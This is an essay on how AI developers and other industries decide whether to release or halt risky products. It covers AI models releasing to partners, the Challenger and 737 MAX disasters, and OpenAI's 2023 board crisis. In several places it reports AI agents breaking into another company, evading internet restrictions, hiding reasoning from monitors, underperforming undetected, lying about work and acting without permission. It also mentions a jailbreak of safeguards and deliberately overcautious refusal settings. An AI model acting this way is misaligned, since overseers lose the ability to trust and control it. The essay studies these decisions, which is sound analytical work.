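Early in training, Anthropic expected Claude Mythos Preview to be unusually capable. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before staff could use it widely, the company's first such review. An early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, the day version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy took effect.

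Testers found that Mythos could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and turn them into working attacks without help. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not make the model generally available. It offered access to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity use only.

Anthropic added in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". It had assessed the catastrophic risks covered by the policy as low, with substantial uncertainty about new biological and chemical weapons. One of the industry's best-known refusals was therefore discretionary, since Anthropic could have released the model without breaking its own rules. The system card uses "we" throughout its account of the decision.

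*Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that partners had the model before 7 April, when Anthropic published the risk analysis that its policy requires for a significantly more capable release. If so, Anthropic explained the risks later than its policy required, even though it limited access to Mythos more than the policy required.

Anthropic did not sell its best model to the general public for two months, and has not published an estimate of what this cost. On 9 June it released a new model to trusted partners as Mythos 5 and to the public as Fable 5, which had safeguards to block dangerous work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable passed risky requests to an older, weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, called the settings "deliberately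 more conservative" and expected them to catch some legitimate scientific work.

Anthropic's release of Fable lasted three days. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the White House on 11 June that it had got past the model's safeguards. Officials spent hours the next day trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A person at Anthropic said the government had given the company 90 minutes to take it down without providing details of the threat. That evening the government imposed export controls that would have barred foreign nationals, including many Anthropic employees, from using the model, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

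Amodei joined the talks after the company learned that the controls were coming. Axios doesn't identify who turned down the earlier requests. Anthropic officials argued that Amazon's method was simple, worked on other models too and revealed no flaw in Fable's safeguards.

This was the marginal risk argument, and Anthropic made it in a hurry with its newest product at stake. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who agreed that the government had overreacted. A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and could have avoided the controls by pausing access. Even if Anthropic was right about the jailbreak, it may have had little basis for refusing a short pause, because it did not yet know what the government was worried about. Fable models later returned to public sale.

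### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI's slowdown began after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to Fortune (2026), the company did not learn of the break-in for a week. OpenAI later deactivated an unreleased model that had played a key part in the break-in, and has never publicly named the model.

OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which other work could restart. These restrictions were in addition to the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on the largest planned run. Some smaller experiments were still on hold in September, after that run had restarted.

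OpenAI also had a second reason for caution. In early August, after several days of tests, it could not rule out that Astra had Critical ability in cybersecurity, so it also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar figure. Its most concrete estimate was that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the monitored models. That expense continues after the pause, so it may eventually exceed the cost of the two lost weeks.

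Altman defended the slowdown in a post on X, writing that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. He did not say whether he had ordered the slowdown. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) notes that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

The pause may also have served OpenAI's interests. Several senior safety staff had recently left, including Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused, so a chief executive who cared only about keeping scarce staff might have made the same decision. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, was more favourable and thought the pause could guide how companies handle such concerns.

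### The release of Astra

By 1 September, OpenAI had much stronger evidence that Astra was dangerous. The company gave Astra 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code, and asked it to turn them into attacks. During the test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it built an attack that let it run commands on a computer after a browser there opened a file.

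OpenAI argued for releasing Astra partly by citing evidence that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, a model involved in the Hugging Face break-in. The company gave each model very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. Without production safeguards, Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

But Astra was harder to supervise. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. When testers told it to underperform deliberately, it could do so undetected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. Most of this evidence came from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide.

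These findings make the good behaviour harder to interpret, because a model that can conceal its reasoning might also behave well only when it detects signs of a test. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised its system card to explain more clearly how the tests related to Astra's training. It added that the lack of observed failures did not show that the model was reliable in other settings. Whoever approved the release may already have known this, but readers of the original card got a less cautious account.

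OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages and with restrictions. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity uses and added monitoring that could stop unauthorised actions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. The staged release reduced the risk from misuse, but gave OpenAI little time to learn from the first group before the model reached a much larger one.

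### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI cancelled Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, twenty-five days after releasing Astra. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model had been due in October and was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had got worse in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes continued without permission, even using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

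Jain also explained why this is hard to correct, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI因安全担忧取消发布GPT-6.1 Astra新模型* (2026). Developers want a model to stay within its authority but also to keep working when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 had become less "lazy" in this sense, but OpenAI judged it still fell short on safety.

The timing was awkward, because OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day. But Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, points out that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other GPT-6 models the week before. It was giving up an upgrade, and customers could still buy its existing models. Customers also dislike software that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold the model back. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

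Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Jain made the decision or explained one that Altman had made. Appendix B of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows either, since the chief executive can delegate. Ray (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed the decision publicly after the Journal's story. OpenAI might have said nothing if reporters had not found out.

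A separate training pause was in force at the time. OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models after an AI agent got round its internet restrictions the week before and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI said its monitoring had flagged the agent within 15 minutes. It had taken the company a week to discover the Hugging Face break-in, so the changes made in August had helped decision-makers learn of incidents in time to act.

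### Disputed releases at xAI, Google and Meta

In the last days of 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok found that it would turn photographs of real women, and sometimes of children, into sexualised images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images in 11 days. In January 2026 the company first limited the tool to paying users of X and then, after regulators intervened, blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

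CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported that Elon Musk had complained to staff some weeks earlier about restrictions on the image generator. The complaint would make him partly responsible for a culture of weak safeguards, but it doesn't show that he approved the settings that caused the harm. xAI had also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, and published one about six weeks later.

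In Google's clearest case of overruled reviewers, their objection failed even though the decision did not rest with the chief executive alone. In April 2023 Bloomberg reported that the company's head of AI governance had overruled members of her team who thought the chatbot Bard was not ready. She replied that she had added to their list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited launch.

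Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experiment in March 2025 and published its model card, a summary of its abilities and risks, about three weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the promises on disclosure it had made in Seoul. Google denied the accusation.

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within about a week somebody had posted them online, which Meta could not undo. Two American senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg in June to ask how Meta had assessed the risk. Meta published the next version openly the following month. Zuckerberg defended the policy in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), partly by arguing that Meta does not make its money by selling access to models. By then open release suited Meta's business, whereas OpenAI or Anthropic would have been giving away their main product.

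In November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted an early Llama model. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company could not take the model back.

### Anthropic's research threshold

One capability threshold in Anthropic's policy is AI that speeds up AI research so much that two years of progress take one. In April 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed this threshold, but it was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models", rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

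Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July, once the threshold was reached, Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) still had to approve the next Risk Report and send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). They needed consent from these bodies only if marginal risk played a major role.

The policy's two promises to delay "highly capable" models appear to cover this kind of system, but both depend on what competitors do. Because OpenAI was close behind, neither promise is likely to have applied, so Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer could apparently continue on their own judgment.

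### What staff fear about unreleased models

Two weeks later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios about models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the monitors a cover story.

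Some thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared executives would put profits ahead of safety.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said the hardest safety work was still ahead and that it might hold back "even when it costs us", giving its delay in pretraining a recent model as an example. In their responses, neither company disputed that staff were worried or said who would decide whether to delay.

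Employees also discussed keeping future frontier models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face break-in, which unreleased models carried out, supports that. Withholding a model would not necessarily hurt a company commercially either. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and companies could sell products built with a model that customers never use directly. A chief executive who withheld such a model from the public would still have to decide what it could do inside the company, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice a mistake.

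The people in Mills's account are anonymous, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to talk to a reporter. Mills also doesn't describe a specific release that an executive approved over their objections. But two dozen people are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled staff, and they have seen models that outside critics have not.

### Why the record is hard to judge

Companies choose whether to publicise a decision to hold back a model. Holding back Mythos advertised how powerful it was, and delaying Astra let OpenAI present itself as responsible. The public would not know about the model that OpenAI deactivated if that model had not been involved in a break-in at another company.

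Suppose two chief executives each consider 20 risky models. One refuses to release ten and announces two of those refusals, while the other refuses to release two and announces both. Outsiders would know of two refusals by each and couldn't tell that the first was more cautious.

Approvals are even harder to judge. If a chief executive overrules an objection and the released model causes no visible harm, outsiders have no evidence that anyone objected. Nobody outside OpenAI can count how often Altman or a delegate has rejected a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group.

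None of these cases shows what a different decision-maker would have done with the same evidence. A committee might also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, given how badly it did in testing, and Google's senior leaders collectively let Bard go ahead. OpenAI's board could have reversed the release of GPT-4o but did not, perhaps because the directors agreed with it, knew too little or did not want a fight. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need records of what advisers recommended before each decision, who made it, and what the directors knew at the time.

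## Executives who overruled engineers in Challenger, the 737 MAX and the Titan submersible

Official inquiries in other industries have produced records of this kind because investigators could demand documents and question the people involved. The best-known inquiries followed disasters, so they are good evidence of how overruling engineers goes wrong, but not of how often it does.

### The night before the Challenger launch

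The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, often called the Rogers Commission, reconstructed the evening before the launch almost hour by hour.

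On the afternoon before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor that made the boosters, learned that the temperature at launch was forecast to be about 26°F. On the coldest flight so far, the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints had been at 53°F, and more soot had leaked past them than on any other flight. Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold rubber hardens and seals more slowly. In a conference call that began at 8:45 p.m., Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching below 53°F.

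Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was in charge of the boosters, attacked the recommendation. George Hardy said he was "appalled" by it, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, objected that NASA had no rule about joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He said such a limit might force NASA to wait until April. Someone also pointed out that soot had leaked on a flight at 75°F. This weakened the engineers' case, and Boisjoly admitted he couldn't quantify the danger.

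Thiokol's staff said they would leave the call for five minutes but stayed off it for thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior of the four managers in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, went through their sketches and photographs again, and gave up when nobody seemed to be listening. Mason then asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers decided among themselves, and at about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody spoke.

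Witnesses disagreed about how hard NASA had pushed Thiokol. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data, but Mulloy denied this. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against the views of their engineers, to accommodate a major customer.

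Hardy would not launch over Thiokol's objection, which gave the company something close to a veto. But Thiokol depended on NASA for business, and it gave up the veto within a few hours.

The officials with authority over the launch didn't know about the dispute, so they never had to overrule anyone. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to report it to the next level. Late that night, Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme's manager, Arnold Aldrich, about bad weather where ships were to recover the boosters, but didn't mention the O-rings. Marshall's director, William Lucas, heard at 5 a.m. that some people at Thiokol had been concerned but that everyone now agreed. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The officials said the same, but it would have been hard for them to say otherwise after the disaster.

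### Who had to prove what

Before a launch, contractors normally had to show that their equipment was ready. Lund testified that on this occasion "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and that he noticed the change only days later.

Suppose the evidence shows only that the chance of failure is between 1% and 30%. With the same evidence, the shuttle stays on the ground if the people who want to launch must prove that the chance is below 0.1%, but flies if the people who want to wait must prove that it is above 50%.

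The engineers could not have met the burden of proof even with perfect foresight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, told Boisjoly that if they had proved all the seals would fail, they would have been wrong, because five of the six joints held.

### Fantasy estimates or routine acceptance

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, mostly from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. NASA flew 135 missions and lost two shuttles. The chance of losing at least two in that many missions would have been about one in a million at the managers' figure and about 39% at the engineers' figure.

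Engineers also disagreed with one another about the risk. NASA management put the chance of a shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers at NASA's Marshall center put it at 1 in 300. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. Rocketdyne's engineers were far more optimistic than Marshall's, which is a reason not to treat a company's technical staff as neutral judges of its product.

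Feynman especially criticized officials for treating past success as proof of safety. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge hasn't fallen down, but it has no safety factor, because its designers never intended the beam to crack at all.

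The sociologist Diane Vaughan offered a different explanation in her book *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster, according to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*. In her account, engineers and managers had together seen damage to the O-rings over several years, analysed it and judged it acceptable, and each safe flight made the next acceptance easier. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". By January 1986, an objection based on incomplete data looked weak by standards that both groups shared. In her view, managers didn't break NASA's rules or knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

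The Commission's own evidence supports much of this. After finding a damaged seal in 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on later launches, and Mulloy waived it six times in a row. His project didn't classify the erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the system for tracking anomalies. Even Boisjoly's charts that night included his reasons for continuing to fly in normal conditions.

Even if Vaughan is right, the managers' reversal mattered. Hardy had said he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection, so Lund could probably have stopped the launch by standing firm. The two accounts suggest different remedies. Protecting people who object would have helped on the night before the launch, but much less on the earlier flights, when the people closest to the problem had already accepted the damage. Those flights needed a limit that the booster project couldn't waive, or a reviewer who hadn't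 grown used to seeing burnt seals.

### How Boeing's targets shaped the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that pushed the nose down, and the pilots couldn't regain control. The main account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But many of the report's findings rest on Boeing emails and interviews with the managers concerned.

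In January 2011, the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that he didn't expect to put new engines on the old 737. That spring, the chief executive of American Airlines called Boeing's chief executive, Jim McNerney, to warn that his airline was about to buy hundreds of planes from Airbus. Boeing then chose to update the 737, at an estimated cost of $3 billion, instead of designing a new aircraft for about $10 billion.

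Boeing also promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 wouldn't need simulator training for the MAX. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per plane if regulators required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and 191 options, so the discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million.

This promise made some safety improvements expensive before anyone had assessed their merits. In 2013, engineers proposed synthetic airspeed, a backup calculation of speed that can also help pilots notice a faulty sensor. A Boeing pilot warned that adding it would probably jeopardise the training goal, and managers rejected the proposal. The House committee thought synthetic airspeed might have given the crew in the first crash another clue. It would probably have mattered less in the second, because those pilots had correctly identified the sensor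 problem.

The same goal affected how Boeing described MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated when it should not have, and judged the result "catastrophic". Under federal guidance, pilots are assumed to respond within four seconds. The following year, employees agreed to present MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might lead to more certification work and training.

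The evidence connects senior people to some of these choices much more firmly than to others:

| Choice | Who made it, on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Updating the old 737 (2011) | Boeing's top executives, after the call to McNerney |
| Avoiding simulator training | A programme-wide directive, backed by the Southwest contract |
| Rejecting synthetic airspeed | Managers; press reports of an engineer's complaint name Michael Teal, the chief project engineer |
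| Presenting MCAS as an addition (2013) | Employees at a meeting |
| Giving MCAS more power (March 2016) | Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme |
| Letting MCAS rely on one sensor | Unclear; Teal said he hadn't known about it |
| Keeping the production line running (2018) | The general manager of the 737 programme, under output targets the chief executive had announced |

When Teal approved the more powerful version of MCAS, he didn't know that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had been slow to respond to it. He said he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom reported to him. Boeing employees had raised the danger of a single faulty sensor in 2015 and 2016, but no senior executive knowingly decided whether to accept that risk.

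Staff had reasons not to press such points. Leverkuhn had countdown clocks put up in the room where managers reviewed the programme, and told investigators that "the value of a day" was one of the programme's mantras. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees whom the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had authorised to check the company's work on the agency's behalf, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

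In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory, emailed the 737's general manager to recommend stopping the production line, because exhausted workers were skipping procedures. When he said at a meeting in July that the military would stop in such conditions, the general manager replied, by Pierson's account, that the military wasn't a profit-making organisation. Boeing kept increasing production. Pierson's warning was about factory work, but the faults in MCAS were in its design, so stopping the line might not have prevented either crash.

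By January 2020 the crashes had cost Boeing nearly $19 billion, and shareholders later sued its directors. The company would have been far better off paying Southwest the $400 million. Its managers made a terrible decision even for the company, so they weren't simply trading lives for profit. They made it partly because nobody with the authority to change course had put the warnings together.

### The chief executive who piloted Titan

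The Titan case is much closer to that of a chief executive with final authority. Stockton Rush co-founded and ran OceanGate, led the design of its submersible, Titan, and piloted it on dives to the wreck of the Titanic. Titan's hull was partly carbon fibre, an unusual material for such depths, and Rush chose not to have an independent body certify the submersible.

In January 2018, David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave the company an inspection report that listed defects and called for more testing of the Titan's hull. OceanGate fired him within days and later sued him. He complained to the federal workplace safety agency but dropped the complaint when he and the company settled.

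Rush relied instead on acoustic sensors to detect damage to the hull. As Titan surfaced from a dive in July 2022, those aboard heard a loud bang, and afterwards the sensors recorded a change in how the hull behaved under pressure. OceanGate kept diving, and on 18 June 2023 the hull imploded, killing Rush and the four others aboard.

US Coast Guard investigators reported in August 2025 that the deaths were preventable. They blamed inadequate design, certification and inspection. They also found that OceanGate had used firings and threats of firing to discourage staff from raising safety concerns, and had failed to investigate the sensor data properly. They concluded that Rush's negligence had contributed to the other four deaths, and would have recommended referring him to prosecutors if he had survived.

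Rush shared the danger with his passengers. This gave him a stronger personal reason to avoid an accident than any shareholding could, but he still didn't listen to warnings. An executive who is sincerely mistaken about a risk will accept it for himself as readily as for everyone else. That weakens the argument that a chief executive will decide carefully if the consequences are personal enough. The case also shows the limits of monitoring, because OceanGate had a warning eleven months before the implosion, but Rush had the power to act on it and wanted to continue.

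### The Tylenol recall

In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide in Tylenol capsules, a painkiller sold by a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. The company first withdrew the affected batches and stopped advertising. Its chief executive, James Burke, wanted to recall the capsules nationwide, but by his account the FBI and the Food and Drug Administration advised him to wait. After a report of another poisoning in California, Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles, worth more than $100 million. Tylenol lost most of its market share, then regained much of it within about a year in tamper-resistant packaging.

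Burke's case supports giving a chief executive the power to stop, since he could commit the whole company to an expensive step within days. It is weaker evidence that he would have acted on a forecast of harm. When Burke acted, seven people had already died, the cause was clear, and customers were unlikely to buy the capsules anyway, whereas Boisjoly was asking NASA to stop before anyone had been hurt.

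Decisions to stop before an accident attract far less attention, even when they succeed. NASA postponed Challenger's launch on 27 January because of strong crosswinds, a few hours before the argument about the O-rings began. Few people would remember that decision if the shuttle had flown safely the next day. Inquiries also don't examine the occasions when executives overruled a worried engineer and turned out to be right.

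### What carries over to AI companies

OceanGate is the only case of the three in which the chief executive clearly overruled the person who objected. NASA's senior officials never heard the objection, and Boeing's top executives set targets under which other people turned proposals down. A committee wouldn't necessarily have done better, because the Thiokol managers reversed the engineers' advice as a group. The disasters are therefore stronger evidence for making sure objections reach the decision-maker intact than for replacing one decision-maker with several.

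OpenAI's rules let a divided Safety Advisory Group send Sam Altman a single recommendation, which could hide the disagreement from him, much as Lucas heard that everyone agreed. Anthropic's directors receive the internal feedback on a Risk Report, but only after the two officers have decided. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, like Lund, appears to have a veto but has no formal protection from the people who want to go ahead.

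Vaughan's account applies most directly to incidents that do little damage. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company paused training, and it did so again after a second incident in September. It could instead have taken comfort in the lack of injuries, as NASA did when its damaged seals held. The danger is that such incidents become routine, and that by the tenth one the company has a standard explanation for carrying on.

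The comparison with AI is weakest on evidence. Feynman could draw on nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, of which 121 had failed. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes, so a researcher who objects to a release will often have less evidence than Boisjoly did. Objectors will also be wrong more often. This makes it even more important who bears the burden of proof, and OpenAI's proposal for safety cases would put it on those who want to proceed.

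Aviation has a regulator that can ground aircraft, but the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after its second crash and had left much of the checking to Boeing employees. American AI developers still write their own safety frameworks.

An AI company that runs its own models can withdraw one after release, whereas NASA couldn't call Challenger back after launch. But the company has to notice a problem before it can respond by withdrawing the model. Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, James Burke, knew about the Tylenol poisonings within days, while OpenAI took a week to notice the Hugging Face break-in.

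## Reversing the chief executive and OpenAI's crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's board has a written right to reverse the chief executive's safety decisions. The company first published this right on 18 December 2023, a month after the board fired Sam Altman and nearly four weeks after it took him back. The directors could presumably have overruled him before then, since they governed the whole organisation, but OpenAI had published no rule on when or how. The November crisis therefore tested the board's power to dismiss a chief executive. The crisis also matters for the reversal right, because the board would have to dismiss a chief executive who ignored a reversal.

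### Five days in November

OpenAI had six directors on the morning of Friday 17 November 2023. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked for the company. The three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, held no equity in it. They were one vote short of a majority, so they needed Sutskever. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, taken in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left and most of the remaining ones were not "obviously friendly" with Altman.

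That Friday the four of them removed Altman as chief executive and director, and Brockman as chairman. The only reason OpenAI (2023) gave in its announcement was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, which made it harder for the directors to do their job. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman was supposed to stay on, but he resigned the same day.

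Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, but its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had no warning of Altman's firing, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to employ Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them, according to Luciano-Adams's report from the trial, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft was also prepared to take over the equity of staff who left. One of OpenAI's co-founders put the cost at about $25 billion, according to Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment* (2026).

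The staff had a great deal of money at stake that weekend, because investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a company valuation of about $86 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's $86 billion share sale in jeopardy after Altman firing* (2023) relayed a report that the deal had been in its final stages and was now in doubt.

Sutskever testified that the directors held a call that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more open to it. The talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which Sutskever could not identify.

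As interim chief executive, Murati pressed for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

On Monday, employees sent the board a letter demanding that all the directors resign and that Altman and Brockman return, and saying that they might otherwise leave for the new Microsoft subsidiary. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* gave an early count, and by the end of the day 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Sutskever also signed and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal, which left three directors resisting the demands. Other investors were still trying to get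 Altman reinstated, and Microsoft had signalled that it would not block this, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

The board gave in late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, became chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others, although Taylor testified that the outgoing directors formally made the appointments. Heeter and Clark reported in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* that the share sale went ahead at the same valuation of $86 billion.

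### Why the directors could not make the dismissal stick

Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to fire Altman, but most of the company's value lay in its employees, who could all leave.

Suppose an employee owned shares worth $5 million at the planned sale price. If only a few colleagues quit, the shares would keep most of their value and the employee would have little reason to join them. If nearly everyone quit, the shares of anyone who stayed might be worth a tenth as much, while Microsoft would take over the shares of those who left. Each person's best choice depended on what the others did, and employees could see the number of signatures rising on a letter. Once most people had signed, anyone who stayed loyal to the board seemed likely to lose a lot of money.

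Signing also did not commit employees to leaving. The signatories threatened only that they "may choose to resign", and colleagues could probably see who had not signed. So 97% is an upper limit on how many would have left. The directors could not find out the true number without risking the company, and losing even half the staff would have badly damaged it.

Data Center Dynamics' *Majority of OpenAI employees say they'll quit and join Microsoft* quotes the signatories' claim that Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everybody. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer made their threat to quit much more credible, gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back, and "changed the calculus" for the directors about how best to pursue OpenAI's mission.

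An exchange that Sutskever described makes her point clearer. In a meeting after the dismissal, executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that it would be consistent. He disagreed at the time but could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right. A non-profit set up to make AI safe might reasonably prefer to close rather than build something dangerous. But if OpenAI had closed that week, the same people would have carried on the work at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to OpenAI's mission. The most drastic step open to the directors would therefore no longer have served their own aims.

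The directors also persuaded almost nobody that they had good reasons. Nadella could not get clear answers from them and suspected jealousy. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told the court that the dismissal was an "incredible betrayal" and that the directors offered him little beyond the claim that he had been less than forthcoming. But the directors also had a 52-page memo that Sutskever had written at the outside directors' request. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another.

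He sent the memo by disappearing email, and only to the outside directors, because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to end them. Secrecy may well have been necessary to win the vote, but it seriously weakened the directors afterwards, when they needed support from staff and investors who had heard none of the evidence. Publishing the memo would probably have exposed Murati too, since she had supplied most of its screenshots.

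The directors also had not prepared for the reaction. Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way". A fuller explanation might have won over some of them, but they would also have weighed the share sale and a guaranteed job.

### Distrust of Altman and disputes about safety

After Altman returned, OpenAI's new board appointed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust between Altman and the previous board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also concluded that the previous board's original statement about the dismissal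 was accurate.

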